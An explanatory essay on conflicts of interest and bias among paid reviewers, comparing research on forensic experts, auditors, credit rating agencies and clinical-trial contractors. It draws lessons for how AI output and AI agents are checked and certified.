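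Later experiments have not always found an effect on the verdict. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany to assess a child's allegation of abuse on behalf of the defence, the court or the accessory prosecution (the alleged victim's side). The three groups' credibility ratings did not differ significantly, but the evidence they stressed did, with the defence's experts giving more weight to points against the child's statement. Using a structured method for comparing explanations did not significantly change the ratings or the evidence stressed. The participants received vouchers worth €5 or €7, so they probably felt little pressure to favour the client. Otzipka and Volbert also describe an earlier experiment in which letters from opposing sides produced no bias.

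### Bias that survives pay for accuracy

Murrie's experts earned the same fee whatever they wrote. If they were knowingly skewing their scores to please a client, a reward for accuracy might have stopped them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tested the effect of such a reward in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), after an experiment with professional auditors.

The auditors, 139 employees of one of the Big Four accounting firms, read five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and they approved its accounting 29% of the time. The other half read that an outside investor had hired them, and they approved it 21% of the time. The auditors had unusual reasons for caution, because they had all recently moved from Arthur Andersen after its collapse and their consent form was titled "Auditor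 independence and bias." The experiment shows that the client made a difference, but not which group was closer to the truth, since the cases had no right answer.

In the test of pay, 112 members of the public worked in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a company and an agent for each. Each agent read the company's details and the client's own valuation, advised the client, and then gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value. Agents were told to make this estimate as impartial as possible, and they earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the $14 million set by a panel of professors. On average, sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

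The form of the agents' main pay had no detectable effect on these private estimates. Some received a flat $9, some a share of their client's gains, and some a small base fee plus up to $10 of "future business" that the client could award at the end. Agents on the flat fee leaned toward their clients even though they gained nothing by agreeing with them. But with only 56 agents across six combinations of side and pay, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of pay.

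Agents hoping for future business were also the least likely to approve their client's valuation unchanged; 17% did so, compared with about half of the others. Most suggested revisions, and two-thirds of those revisions were to a more extreme figure, meaning a higher price for a seller or a lower one for a buyer. A reviewer who wants repeat work might likewise make many comments but none that the client would object to.

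Moore and colleagues argue that bias of this kind is typically unconscious. Agents who knew how far their role had moved their estimates could have corrected their private estimates and collected the $3. When the experimenters asked how large the effect was, sellers' agents thought their role had raised their estimates by $0.89 million on average, and buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered them by $0.13 million. Together, these amounts account for about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap.

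"Unconscious" is a bit strong, since the agents rated their own bias at 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. They knew they were biased but badly underestimated how much. The $3 may also have been too little to make anyone start over. A follow-up experiment makes this less likely, because 57% of agents bet money that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, when only 25% of the estimates were.

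*(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) describes a similar "blind spot" among Murrie's experts. Those in public jobs thought private practitioners were vulnerable, and experienced experts said the same of inexperienced ones. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for how professionals become compromised without noticing.

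Remedies that only punish fraud don't deter a reviewer who sincerely thinks a doubtful claim is acceptable. She doesn't expect to go to prison for passing it, so a longer sentence makes no difference to her. Moore and colleagues raise this objection to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which increased US criminal penalties for accounting fraud. They add that the punishment is distant and unlikely, while the auditor knows the client personally.

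Penalties for fraud can still deter people who lie on purpose. Liability for mistakes, whatever the reviewer's intentions, could do more, because it gives a firm a reason to pay for a second reader or to keep the client's name off the file. Other remedies have to change the reviewer's situation, such as who selects her. Experimenters have also tested changes to who selects the reviewer, as well as the disclosure of conflicts.

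### How many AI errors people catch

People also miss errors in AI output when they have no client to please. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that the workers were told an AI system had extracted. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, and four of the seven that counted toward the results were wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had made some of the ratings wrong by two to four points. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, describes a study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which junior clinicians reviewed medical information containing hallucinations from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

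| Who checked | Kind of error | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers (Beck and colleagues) | Mistyped figure | 82% |
| Online workers | Real figure from the wrong year or category | 77% |
| Online workers | Figure that breaks a definition given in the instructions | 31% |
| Experts (*EduPanel*) | Rating 4 points off | 55% |
| Experts | Rating 3 points off | 41% |
| Experts | Rating 2 points off | 29% |
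| Junior clinicians (Ashoo) | Hallucination in medical information | 15.8% |

The tasks differ too much to rank the three groups fairly. In Beck's experiment, workers did well when they could compare a figure with the table in front of them, but badly when they had to understand a rule. They also made the opposite mistake of rejecting a correct figure. Seeing why it was correct took some knowledge, and only 21% of workers accepted it.

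Clients who pay for a human check are mostly paying for the harder kind of check. In the earlier example of the $40 reading, the penalty needed to make a careful reading worthwhile rises from $7,600 to about $24,500 if the reading catches 31% of faults instead of all of them. Higher stakes don't seem to make people better at spotting faults. The junior clinicians did no better when the clinical stakes were higher, and 13% of them found no hallucinations.

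Training in the use of AI doesn't fully protect people from its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of such training, worked through six invented cases. They could consult GPT-4o, which gave one group sound suggestions and the other suggestions with serious errors inserted. The reported scores were 90% for the first group and 76% for the second. Since every physician had the training, the trial can't show whether it helped.

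Errors were much rarer in a randomised trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI system's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and 12 observations, a tenth of the wrong predictions, met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. Improvements from using the system outnumbered the losses. Over-trust can therefore do less harm than working without AI, which is a reason to be careful about remedies that make reviewers distrust everything.

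### Time, pay and the appearance of support

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. They worked under time pressure on half of the images. The experts abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong AI estimate about 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the errors larger, because hurried experts moved further toward the AI's estimate. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

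Bonus pay had no effect in Beck's experiment, but the bonus was small. Workers earned £1.95 for the task, and the most accurate 10% received another £0.75. An average worker could expect about 7.5 pence from the bonus, so the result is little evidence about the effect of professional fees. Beck and colleagues suspect that the workers were already trying hard and were limited by the difficulty of the task.

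Workers marked fewer figures as wrong when they had to supply the right figure for each one they marked. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, so overall accuracy was about the same (68% with the requirement, 66% without). A service that both reviews and repairs AI text for a flat fee gives its reviewers the same reason to report fewer errors, since each one adds work.

Fahn and Li refer to evidence that reviewers relax after an automated check, but do not name a study. The closest evidence among these experiments is about citations, which can also make an answer look already checked. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians dermatology questions, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources and let them change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48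 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI system was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the citations supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, so some physicians may have judged a source supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. The numbers are also small. Still, the finding gives some reason to doubt sellers who claim that AI output "with sources" is easier to verify.

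Reading less carefully after an automated check would be most dangerous where the check is weak. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and all the systems together caught 93, so they missed partly different errors. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper.

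*Counting the Bandages* (2026) comes close to directly testing the model in which a reviewer reads carefully only if errors are common enough, although its reviewer was an AI system. The reviewer was told that looking up one line would take 3 minutes and that a missed error would lose 10 hours. Checking every line would take 27 minutes, so it would save time on average only if the chance of an error was above 27/600, or 4.5%. Almost every review checked either every line or none, and the switch came near 4.5%. People may not stop checking so abruptly, but a buyer who uses an AI reviewer should probably not tell it that errors are rare.

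### Payer bias and over-trust

A missed error alone doesn't show why the reviewer missed it. Suppose a chatbot vendor hires a reviewer, and she approves a reply that promises a refund the customer isn't entitled to. She may have favoured the vendor, or she may have believed the reply because it was fluently written. When the party being assessed pays the reviewer, both influences push her toward approval.

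Payer bias and over-trust have opposite effects when the client wants the reviewer to find faults. For example, a customer seeking a refund for an AI-written report might hire the same reviewer to examine it. Payer bias would then lead her to object too much, while over-trust would still lead her to object too little.

The distinction matters because a remedy for conflicts of interest can leave over-trust in place, and vice versa. Having someone other than the vendor hire the reviewer removes a reason to favour the vendor, but the physicians in these trials had no vendor to please and still followed wrong advice. Using sceptical reviewers partly addresses over-trust, since workers with a less favourable view of AI caught more of the errors in Beck's study, though they also raised more false alarms. But a sceptical reviewer who depends on one client for half her income still has a financial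 reason to favour that client.

Having reviewers reach their own view before they see the AI system's answer may not keep their judgement independent. Chanda's physicians did this and still gave up 17 of their 48 correct answers. Moore's auditors were no less influenced by their client when they worked out the proper accounting before seeing the company's version. Where a review can be broken into specific questions with checkable answers, doing so looks more promising for both problems, because experts favoured their side less on the structured tool and online workers caught more errors when they could compare figures directly.

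Accountability could help or hurt, depending on whom the reviewer answers to. Moore and colleagues cite earlier research in which auditors who felt accountable to the client were more likely to issue a favourable report than those who felt accountable to colleagues in their own firm. None of the experiments on AI output described above varied whom reviewers were accountable to or included a paying client. A researcher could test the effects of the client and of AI attribution together by giving reviewers the same report with the same planted errors, telling half that the seller had hired them and half that the buyer had, and within each half attributing the report to either an AI system or a person.

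### Repeat business in a one-day experiment

Murrie's experts met the lawyer for 15 minutes, and Moore's agents could receive at most $10. Both groups were under far less pressure than a reviewer who has worked with the same marketing agency for five years. Murrie and colleagues argue that the pressure in real cases is stronger than in their experiment because experts may deal with the lawyers for weeks or months. That is plausible, but real experts also face cross-examination and have reputations to protect, and the experiment lacked these restraints.

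Laboratory tasks also tend to contain far more errors than ordinary work. More than half of Beck's scored figures were wrong, which gave participants a reason to stay alert that a reviewer who sees one bad document in a hundred doesn't have. The experiments were also too short for anyone to learn from losing a client. A reviewer who loses a client over a blunt report may write the next one more gently, and perhaps after a few years she no longer notices that she is doing it. Researchers need records of the same verifiers and clients over many years to observe this.

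## Credit ratings: statistical evidence on shopping and fee dependence

Credit ratings have long records, which laboratory studies lack. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch have graded many of the same borrowers for decades, so researchers can compare the grades with one another and with later defaults. The scale runs from AAA, for the safest debt, down to C or D. Most letter grades are subdivided, as in BBB+ and BBB−, and each step on the scale is called a notch. Debt rated BBB− or better is "investment grade", and many insurers and pension funds hold little else.

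### How an issuer buys a rating

For decades investors paid for ratings. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a US Senate subcommittee report, calls this the subscriber-pays model. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. A common explanation is that photocopiers let investors share ratings without paying for them. Anyone who sold reviews of AI systems to customers instead of vendors would face the same problem.

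The conflict of interest is easiest to see in structured debt, which a bank makes by pooling loans. In a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), the income from the pool goes to several classes of investors in order. The top class, or tranche, gets paid first, so it can earn a AAA rating even if many of the underlying loans are poor. The agency decides how large the AAA tranche may be, and the bank wants it large because investors accept lower interest on AAA debt.

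Before the sale, the bank can ask several agencies for a preliminary view. It can accept an agency's answer, change the deal and ask again, or drop that agency and publish only a rival's rating. In the years before the 2008 crisis, an agency the bank dropped earned little or nothing. The Senate report puts the fee for rating a CDO at $30,000 to $750,000. An ordinary company has fewer options, since it can't redesign its whole business to suit an agency.

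### The years when only Moody's charged issuers

Moody's began charging bond issuers instead of investors four years before S&P did. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this gap as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of nearly 800 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While S&P still charged investors, it rated the bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

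The economy can't easily explain this, because a recession or recovery should have moved Moody's ratings of the same bonds too. S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds with larger expected fees or lower credit quality, where Jiang and colleagues expected the conflict to be worse. An innocent explanation is that paying issuers shared information showing that their bonds were safer than S&P's analysts had thought. That should probably have raised some of the other issuers' ratings as well, although weak borrowers may have had the most to explain.

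Every bond in the comparison had both ratings, so the issuers had not hidden the worse one. The result therefore suggests fee dependence rather than shopping, but it comes from one change at one agency more than fifty years ago.

### Large clients and a new competitor

If rating agencies fear losing income, we would expect them to favour their largest clients. Hau and Efing (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, tested this on securities backed by mortgages and other loans. After controlling for lasting differences between issuers and for many risk factors, they found that agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. The advantage was larger for very complex deals and for deals sold during the credit boom.

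He, Qian and Strahan (2012), in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, found that mortgage-backed securities sold by large issuers between 2004 and 2006 had higher initial yields than similar securities from small issuers, and that their prices later fell further. Investors apparently suspected that the large issuers' ratings were more inflated, and they seem to have been right.

A more recent test uses loans whose interest rate rises automatically when an agency downgrades the borrower. A downgrade then costs the client more, which gives it more reason to resent the downgrade. Herpfer and Maturana (2025) found in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* that agencies were slower and less likely to downgrade these borrowers, particularly when the borrower was among the agency's most profitable clients. They checked whether safer firms choose such loans, whether borrowers reduce their debts to avoid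 a downgrade and whether borrowers hide information, but none of these explained the result. The favouritism continued after the large agencies' legal settlements with the US government.

*Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation* (Covitz and Harrison, 2004) did not find that clients have this influence. Covitz and Harrison examined about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P. They reasoned that if an agency delays a downgrade to protect a client, bond traders will notice the trouble first and the price will fall long before the downgrade. The delay should be longest for the clients an agency most wants to keep. They did not find this pattern, and concluded that agencies cared mainly about their reputations.

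Their data predate the mid-2000s boom and cover ordinary bonds. Most large US issuers had both Moody's and S&P rate these bonds, so a threat to leave either agency was not very credible. That can't be the whole explanation, since Herpfer and Maturana also studied ordinary companies. Perhaps agencies resist a client's general displeasure fairly well but give way when a downgrade would cost the client a specific amount of money.

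Fitch's growth made issuers' threat to switch agencies more credible. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) compared industries in which Fitch gained market share at different rates. Where Fitch's share was one standard deviation higher, ratings were between a tenth and a half of a notch higher. Higher ratings could mean safer borrowers, so they also checked whether ratings remained informative. As Fitch's share grew, ratings from Moody's and S&P were less correlated with bond yields and predicted default less accurately.

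This result is disputed because Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have been higher anyway. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after allowing for unobserved differences between industries. The evidence that agencies favour large clients looks stronger than the evidence that an extra competitor lowers standards for everyone.

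### Shopping and pressure before the 2008 crisis

By mid-2009, agencies had downgraded 90% of the CDO tranches from 2005 to 2007 that were originally rated AAA, according to figures quoted in a review of rating research by Bae, Driss and Roberts. Conflicts of interest don't explain all of these downgrades. The agencies' models underestimated how many mortgages would default together if house prices fell nationwide, so an honest analyst using the same model would have made the same mistake.

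In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang compared one agency's ratings with the output of its own model. In 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, the AAA tranches were on average 12.1% larger than the model implied. Griffin and Tang could not explain the adjustments by the factors that might have justified them, but the increases were largest for deals where the model allowed only a small AAA tranche. Before April 2007, about 91% of the AAA tranches met only the agency's default standard for AA.

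In this case the model's unadjusted output was more accurate than the ratings the agency published, although analysts often have good reasons to overrule a model. Deals with larger adjustments were also downgraded more severely later. This fits the experiment in which forensic experts favoured their side more when they used a tool that left more to their judgement.

Large adjustments could come from banks shopping for ratings or from agencies giving in to pressure. *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, by Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, separated the two by comparing tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P with tranches that had only one AAA rating. The tranches with two AAA ratings defaulted more often. If agencies were honest and banks merely hid bad ratings, those tranches should have been safer, because they had passed two tests.

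They also found that an agency raised its ratings above its own model's output when its competitor had more lenient assumptions, which they call catering. A bank then had no need to switch agencies, because its agency had already matched the rival. An outsider who counted only the deals that changed agency would therefore have missed most of the catering. The Senate report reproduces a 2004 email in which an S&P employee describes a meeting about adjusting CDO criteria "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals".

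The best evidence on plain shopping comes from corporate bonds. Agencies differ in how they see particular companies, so one may tend to rate a given firm half a notch higher than the others do. Kronlund (2020), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, estimated these tendencies and checked which agencies rated each firm's new bonds. Firms were more likely to have ratings from agencies that tended to rate them higher, especially for bonds with a single rating. Issuers also often delayed a less favourable rating until they had sold the bond. Both effects were greatest for complex bonds, as the theory of shopping among honest raters predicts.

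Bonds with inflated ratings were more likely to default, but their buyers partly protected themselves by demanding higher yields. Issuers may still benefit from shopping even when investors notice, because some buyers need a rating for reasons other than the information it provides. Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, argued that agencies owe much of their income to regulations that use ratings to restrict what institutions may hold. An agency could then stay in business even if nobody found its ratings informative.

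### When the investor pays

The history of S&P suggests having investors pay for ratings again as a remedy. Some agencies are still paid by investors, and researchers use their ratings as a benchmark for the others. Badoer, Demiroglu and James, in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, report that investors charge a borrower more when its issuer-paid rating is higher than its investor-paid one. So investors seem to consider the ratings they pay for more accurate.

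But investors don't always want accurate ratings. A life insurer must hold capital, meaning its own money, against possible losses on its bonds, and it can hold less for bonds with better ratings. It therefore benefits when a risky bond that pays high interest gets a good rating. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. Such upgrades would suit a life insurer, although a study of one agency can't rule out that the pattern comes from something peculiar to its methods.

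Banks in India also have a reason to seek high ratings, because they use ratings of their own loans to calculate how much capital they need. Gopalan, Gopalan and Koharki (2019), in *Assessing the Quality of Bank Loan Ratings*, found that ratings were biased upward for borrowers about whom outsiders knew little. Those ratings also responded less to changes in the borrowers' finances. Agencies apparently yield to pressure for high ratings more easily when nobody else can check them.

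For the purposes of the capital rule, the investor in both cases is closer to the assessed party than to the relying party, even though it loses money if the loan goes bad. The regulator relies on the rating, and the insurer's policyholders or the bank's depositors depend on the regulator. They see neither the rating nor the loan.

### Private ratings in insurers' accounts

The same conflict now affects a much larger market, private credit, which consists of loans and bonds that rarely or never trade publicly. Agencies often rate them in private letters that only the payer and a few others can read. US life insurers held about $481 billion of privately rated assets at the end of 2025, or about 12% of their rated credit portfolio, up from less than 2% in 2018, according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*.

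The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that small and mid-sized agencies, including Egan-Jones, KBRA (formerly Kroll) and Morningstar DBRS, issued over 80% of the private ratings that insurers use, according to the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025). The three largest agencies rated roughly 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while the number rated by specialised firms rose from about 2,000 to 7,000, according to International Monetary Fund figures cited by Institutional Investor. Leniency could explain this growth, but so could specialisation in a kind of debt that the large agencies had neglected.

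A 2021 change in US capital rules helps show what insurers wanted from private ratings. Until then, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the states' insurance rules, put bonds into six broad categories, and an insurer needed capital of 0.39% of a bond's value whether the rating was AAA or A−. The reform introduced twenty categories, cutting the requirement to 0.16% for AAA and raising it to 1.02% for A−. Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit*, found that the insurers with the most to lose from this change moved further into privately rated bonds, especially if they were short of capital.

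Gschossmann and colleagues then compared bonds from the same company in the same quarter. Private ratings led to capital requirements about 1.9 percentage points lower than public ratings did. Within a rating category, privately rated bonds also paid about 0.95 percentage points more interest, or some $950,000 a year on a $100 million bond. The reform's more precise rule had made an inflated rating worth more. On paper, the reform also made insurers' portfolios safer, but about half of that improvement disappeared after the researchers corrected for inflated ratings.

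In *Market Knows Best*, Drexler and Polacek (2026) compared defaults among bonds that insurers bought between 2020 and 2024. Investment-grade bonds with private ratings defaulted at 0.43% a year, against 0.09% for those with public ratings. Below investment grade, the two kinds defaulted about equally often. Only 64 privately rated issues defaulted in all.

Drexler and Polacek also showed why ratings inflation shouldn't be measured by yields alone. Privately rated bonds yielded 1.26 percentage points more than publicly rated ones in the same category, a difference equal to about three notches, but part of that extra yield compensates buyers for holding bonds that are hard to sell. Measured by defaults, the inflation was about one notch across all bonds and three among investment-grade bonds. Once Drexler and Polacek took yields into account, a private rating added almost no information about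 which bonds would default. The insurers and sellers who set the prices seem to have known roughly how risky the bonds were, so the inflated ratings mostly distorted capital requirements.

Drexler and Polacek treat the investor as the payer for private ratings, and so contrast their result with the case of S&P in the 1970s. Other accounts describe these ratings as visible to the issuer and selected investors, so the investor may not always be the payer. The issuer and the investor both benefit from a high grade, whoever pays.

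### What the regulators found and did

Analysts in the NAIC's Securities Valuation Office grade some securities. In 2023, 109 securities moved from the office's grades to private ratings. About 97% received a better grade, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024). The average improvement was 2.74 notches. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* puts the improvement at 3.01 notches for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones.

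The NAIC withdrew its report on this comparison in May 2025 amid a dispute between agencies. KBRA, one of the agencies it concerned, objected that the sample's 109 securities were a tiny part of the 8,152 that insurers held with private ratings. Selection bias is a more serious problem than sample size, because an insurer has little reason to replace the office's grade unless it expects a better one. Even if private agencies were honest and disagreed with the office only at random, insurers would mostly switch the securities that those agencies rated higher. The comparison therefore can't distinguish lenient agencies from insurers who shop for ratings.

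Li, Oh and Ricciardi at Columbia Business School later examined more than $4 trillion of assets, without relying on those 109 securities. They found that privately rated debt was about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated debt with the same grade, The Royal Gazette reports. They estimated that the private ratings were inflated by two to three notches, and that accurate ratings would require insurers to hold about $4.5 billion more capital. KBRA and Morningstar replied that they use the same standards for public and private ratings. Morningstar called the conclusions "severely flawed" and complained that the researchers had grouped all the agencies together. That complaint has some merit, because the data don't show which agency rated the debts that suffered losses, so a careful agency can't use them to defend its ratings.

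The amount of capital at stake is modest for a whole industry, and losses so far have been below 1%, though in fairly calm years. Harris and Healy (2025) report in *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings* that the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has warned that inflated private ratings could add to the risk of fire sales in a crisis.

Regulators have acted slowly. In 2004 the NAIC let insurers skip its review for any bond that a recognised agency had rated, and converted the agency's grade directly into a capital category. It later required insurers to show proof of a private rating and, from 2022, the agency's written reasons for it. The NAIC also gave itself the power to override a rating it considers unreasonable. KBRA's *Private Credit* notes that this power missed its planned start in January 2026, but according to NAIC minutes it was operational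 by that summer.

Under the procedure in the NAIC's brief, its analysts can ask to remove a rating only if their grade differs from it by at least three notches. The threshold keeps regulators from challenging ratings over honest differences of opinion. It also lets an agency inflate every rating by two notches, the lower end of the Columbia estimate.

The NAIC is also developing a way to test each agency as a whole, and could bar those with persistent problems. This could catch a steady two-notch bias that reviews of single bonds would let through. In September 2026, the association defended its supervision of private credit after criticism from Senator Elizabeth Warren (Claims Journal, *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren*, 2026). *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes further checks on ratings,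 valuations and offshore reinsurance.

### Complex systems, few clients and rules that require a pass

Assessing a whole AI agent is more like rating a CDO than rating an ordinary company, because the vendor can change the agent and resubmit it, and the assessor has to decide which failures are serious. An assessor could guard against the kind of adjustments that inflated CDO ratings by publishing the raw results of a fixed set of tests next to its final verdict and explaining any difference. Customers could then at least see how often the assessor's judgement favoured the vendor.

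The evidence on large clients is a concern for anyone planning to audit the most advanced AI models, because only a handful of companies make them. An auditor in that market may be unable to keep each client below about 9% of its business, the threshold in the earlier example of fee dependence. A freelance reviewer of AI-written documents can find hundreds of clients but has less reputation to protect.

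The rules for accepting certificates may matter even more than who pays for them. If a company's purchasing policy accepts any certificate from any recognised auditor, vendors have a reason to look for the most lenient one. Having the company pay the auditor itself wouldn't help much if its purchasing manager mainly needs a pass, as an insurer does under the capital rule. The company could instead keep the right to reject a certificate and record which auditors' certificates later prove wrong.

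Bond investors could demand more interest when they distrusted a rating, a protection that customers for AI systems lack. Researchers could later measure that distrust from bond prices. They can't measure distrust of an AI agent's certificate the same way, because the agent's price reflects many things besides its reliability. Insurance premiums might be the closest equivalent, if insurers with their own money at risk charged more to cover agents that a particular auditor had passed.

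## Clinical trials: what inspections of contract research firms and ethics boards found

Drug regulators can visit a laboratory and read its files, so their inspection reports describe in detail how paid testers cheat. Researchers who study credit ratings, by contrast, have to infer what an agency did from prices and defaults.

### What the firms and boards sell

Drug companies, known as sponsors, choose and pay the contract research organisations (CROs) that run their trials. Most of the drug cases below involve bioequivalence studies, which regulators usually rely on to approve a generic copy of an existing drug. Volunteers take the copy and the original on separate occasions, and the CRO measures how much of the drug is in their blood over the following hours. The copy passes if the two sets of measurements are close enough.

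A contract research firm produces the data itself, so it isn't quite a verifier in the sense used so far. Its nearest equivalent in the AI market is the tester who runs a company's AI agent and records what the agent does. An ethics board, known in the US as an institutional review board, is more like a certifier. It reads the plan for a study and decides whether the risks to volunteers are acceptable. Universities run many of these boards, but commercial boards make the same decision for a fee.

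Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can inspect a CRO's files, compare a sponsor's data with data from other studies, and reject data for a drug that is already on sale. But the FDA cannot inspect every test site and has to rely on companies to submit accurate information (Wechsler 2019, *Data Integrity Violations Draw Strong FDA Rebukes*). It holds sponsors responsible for their data (FDA, *Notifications on Data Integrity*). A sponsor therefore risks losing its product if the CRO cheats, while an AI vendor with a worthless certificate may lose nothing.

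### Tests that nobody ran

GVK Biosciences tested generic drugs in Hyderabad, India. French inspectors examined electrocardiograms (recordings of volunteers' heartbeats) there in May 2014, according to Mezher's *EMA Recommends Suspending Drugs over GVK Data Integrity Issues* (2015). They found apparent falsification in all nine trials they looked at, involving at least ten people, according to the law firm Irwin Mitchell's *European Medicines Agency recommends suspension of 79 UK drugs*. GVK had submitted one person's results for several volunteers, according to FDAnews' *700 Drugs Face Suspension in EU Over GVK Biosciences Flap*.

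Trials use electrocardiograms to protect volunteers' health, and the results don't show whether a generic drug matches the original. Faking one probably saved the staff some work without making the client's drug look any better. Such faking is close to rubber-stamping, and it could have happened no matter who was paying.

The FDA has recently found similar shortcuts at laboratories that test medical devices. Device makers pay these laboratories to find out, for example, whether a material irritates or poisons living tissue. The FDA's (2026) letter to CCIC Huatongwei, a laboratory in Suzhou, China, listed rabbit studies with identical tissue findings, guinea pigs whose weights matched those in other studies, and mice that gained weight at every weighing. Real animals vary more than this. Staff had also photocopied observation records from one study for use in another. The FDA concluded that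 the laboratory had copied results or created false or otherwise invalid ones.

The laboratory's explanations included a pathologist who had since resigned, inadequate training and an unclear scoring standard. The study director, who is responsible for the whole study, said she had not examined the tissue slides. She checked the number of slides and copied the pathologist's findings into the report, which the laboratory described as common practice among contract research firms. Although a study director may reasonably rely on a specialist, the FDA's inspectors found that she had also signed the pathology records, so a reader would have seen two names on records of slides that only the pathologist had reportedly examined.

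The FDA now rejects all data from this laboratory and two others in China, SDWH and Mid-Link, until they fix the problems, according to its list of device-testing notices. The letter to Mid-Link is dated February 2025. In a June 2026 notice described in Lachman Consultants' *Data Integrity in Device Submissions* (2026), the FDA reported an increase in unreliable data from outside laboratories and told device makers to verify all test results independently.

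### Samples swapped to pass

At Semler Research in Bangalore, the cheating appears to have helped the client directly. FDA inspectors who visited in September and October 2015 found a spreadsheet on the company's server listing volunteers whose blood samples had been replaced with another volunteer's. The FDA's letter to Semler reproduces 20 such pairs from one study. When the inspectors asked Semler to plot the drug levels for each pair, the curves were almost identical.

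A volunteer who absorbs a generic drug and the original differently can make a bioequivalence study more likely to fail. A research firm can avoid this by replacing that volunteer's blood samples with samples from someone who absorbs both drugs similarly. The FDA asked Semler, a contract research firm, why it had records of substitutions made so that studies would meet the bioequivalence criteria.

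Inspectors from the World Health Organization (WHO) also visited Semler in January and December 2015. They compared the curves of particular pairs of volunteers and found manipulation in at least five studies, according to Pharma Focus Asia's *Semler gets WHO notice of concern*. They thought several staff at different levels must have worked together.

Semler argued that staff could not have swapped the samples because it had retested a subset and obtained consistent results. But if a tube contains the wrong person's blood, retesting it gives the same wrong answer. Rechecking an AI reviewer's work has the same weakness if the second reviewer sees only the evidence that the first one kept.

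Semler also hired outside consultants to audit the studies. According to the FDA's letter, they found no direct evidence of swapping but saw the same suspicious patterns, which they could not explain by normal physiology. Semler later sued the FDA for $50 million and described the audit as having found no evidence of manipulation, leaving out the suspicious patterns (Brennan, 2018, *A Rogue CRO Employee, a Suspect Spreadsheet, and now a $50m Lawsuit*).

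In the lawsuit, Semler said it believed an employee had planted the spreadsheet to help a competitor. That could explain the spreadsheet, but not why so many pairs of volunteers had nearly identical blood levels.

The evidence against Synchron Research Services, in Ahmedabad, was statistical too. Volunteers' results split into two distinct groups around the middle of a study. The FDA said normal variation between people would not produce that split. Someone might have looked at the early results and altered the later ones, although the split alone doesn't prove that. The FDA also found unexplained study records during its inspection and concluded that Synchron had submitted falsified data.

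### Who found the failures

| Firm | Who exposed the problem | What gave it away | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cetero, US | An insider, then the company; FDA inspections in 2010 | Whistleblower's report | About 100 drugs |
| GVK, India | French regulator, 2014 | Repeated heart traces | About 700 forms and strengths suspended in the EU |
| Semler, India | FDA and WHO, 2015 | Spreadsheet and matching blood curves | Close to 300 products suspended in the EU |
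| Synchron, India | FDA, notice in 2021 | Results that split mid-study | About 100 medicines suspended in the EU |
| Synapse Labs, India | Spanish regulator, 2020 and 2022 | Irregular data and records | Over 400 medicines reviewed, 72 suspended in France |
| Three device laboratories, China | FDA, letters in 2025 and 2026 | Data copied between studies | Number not published |

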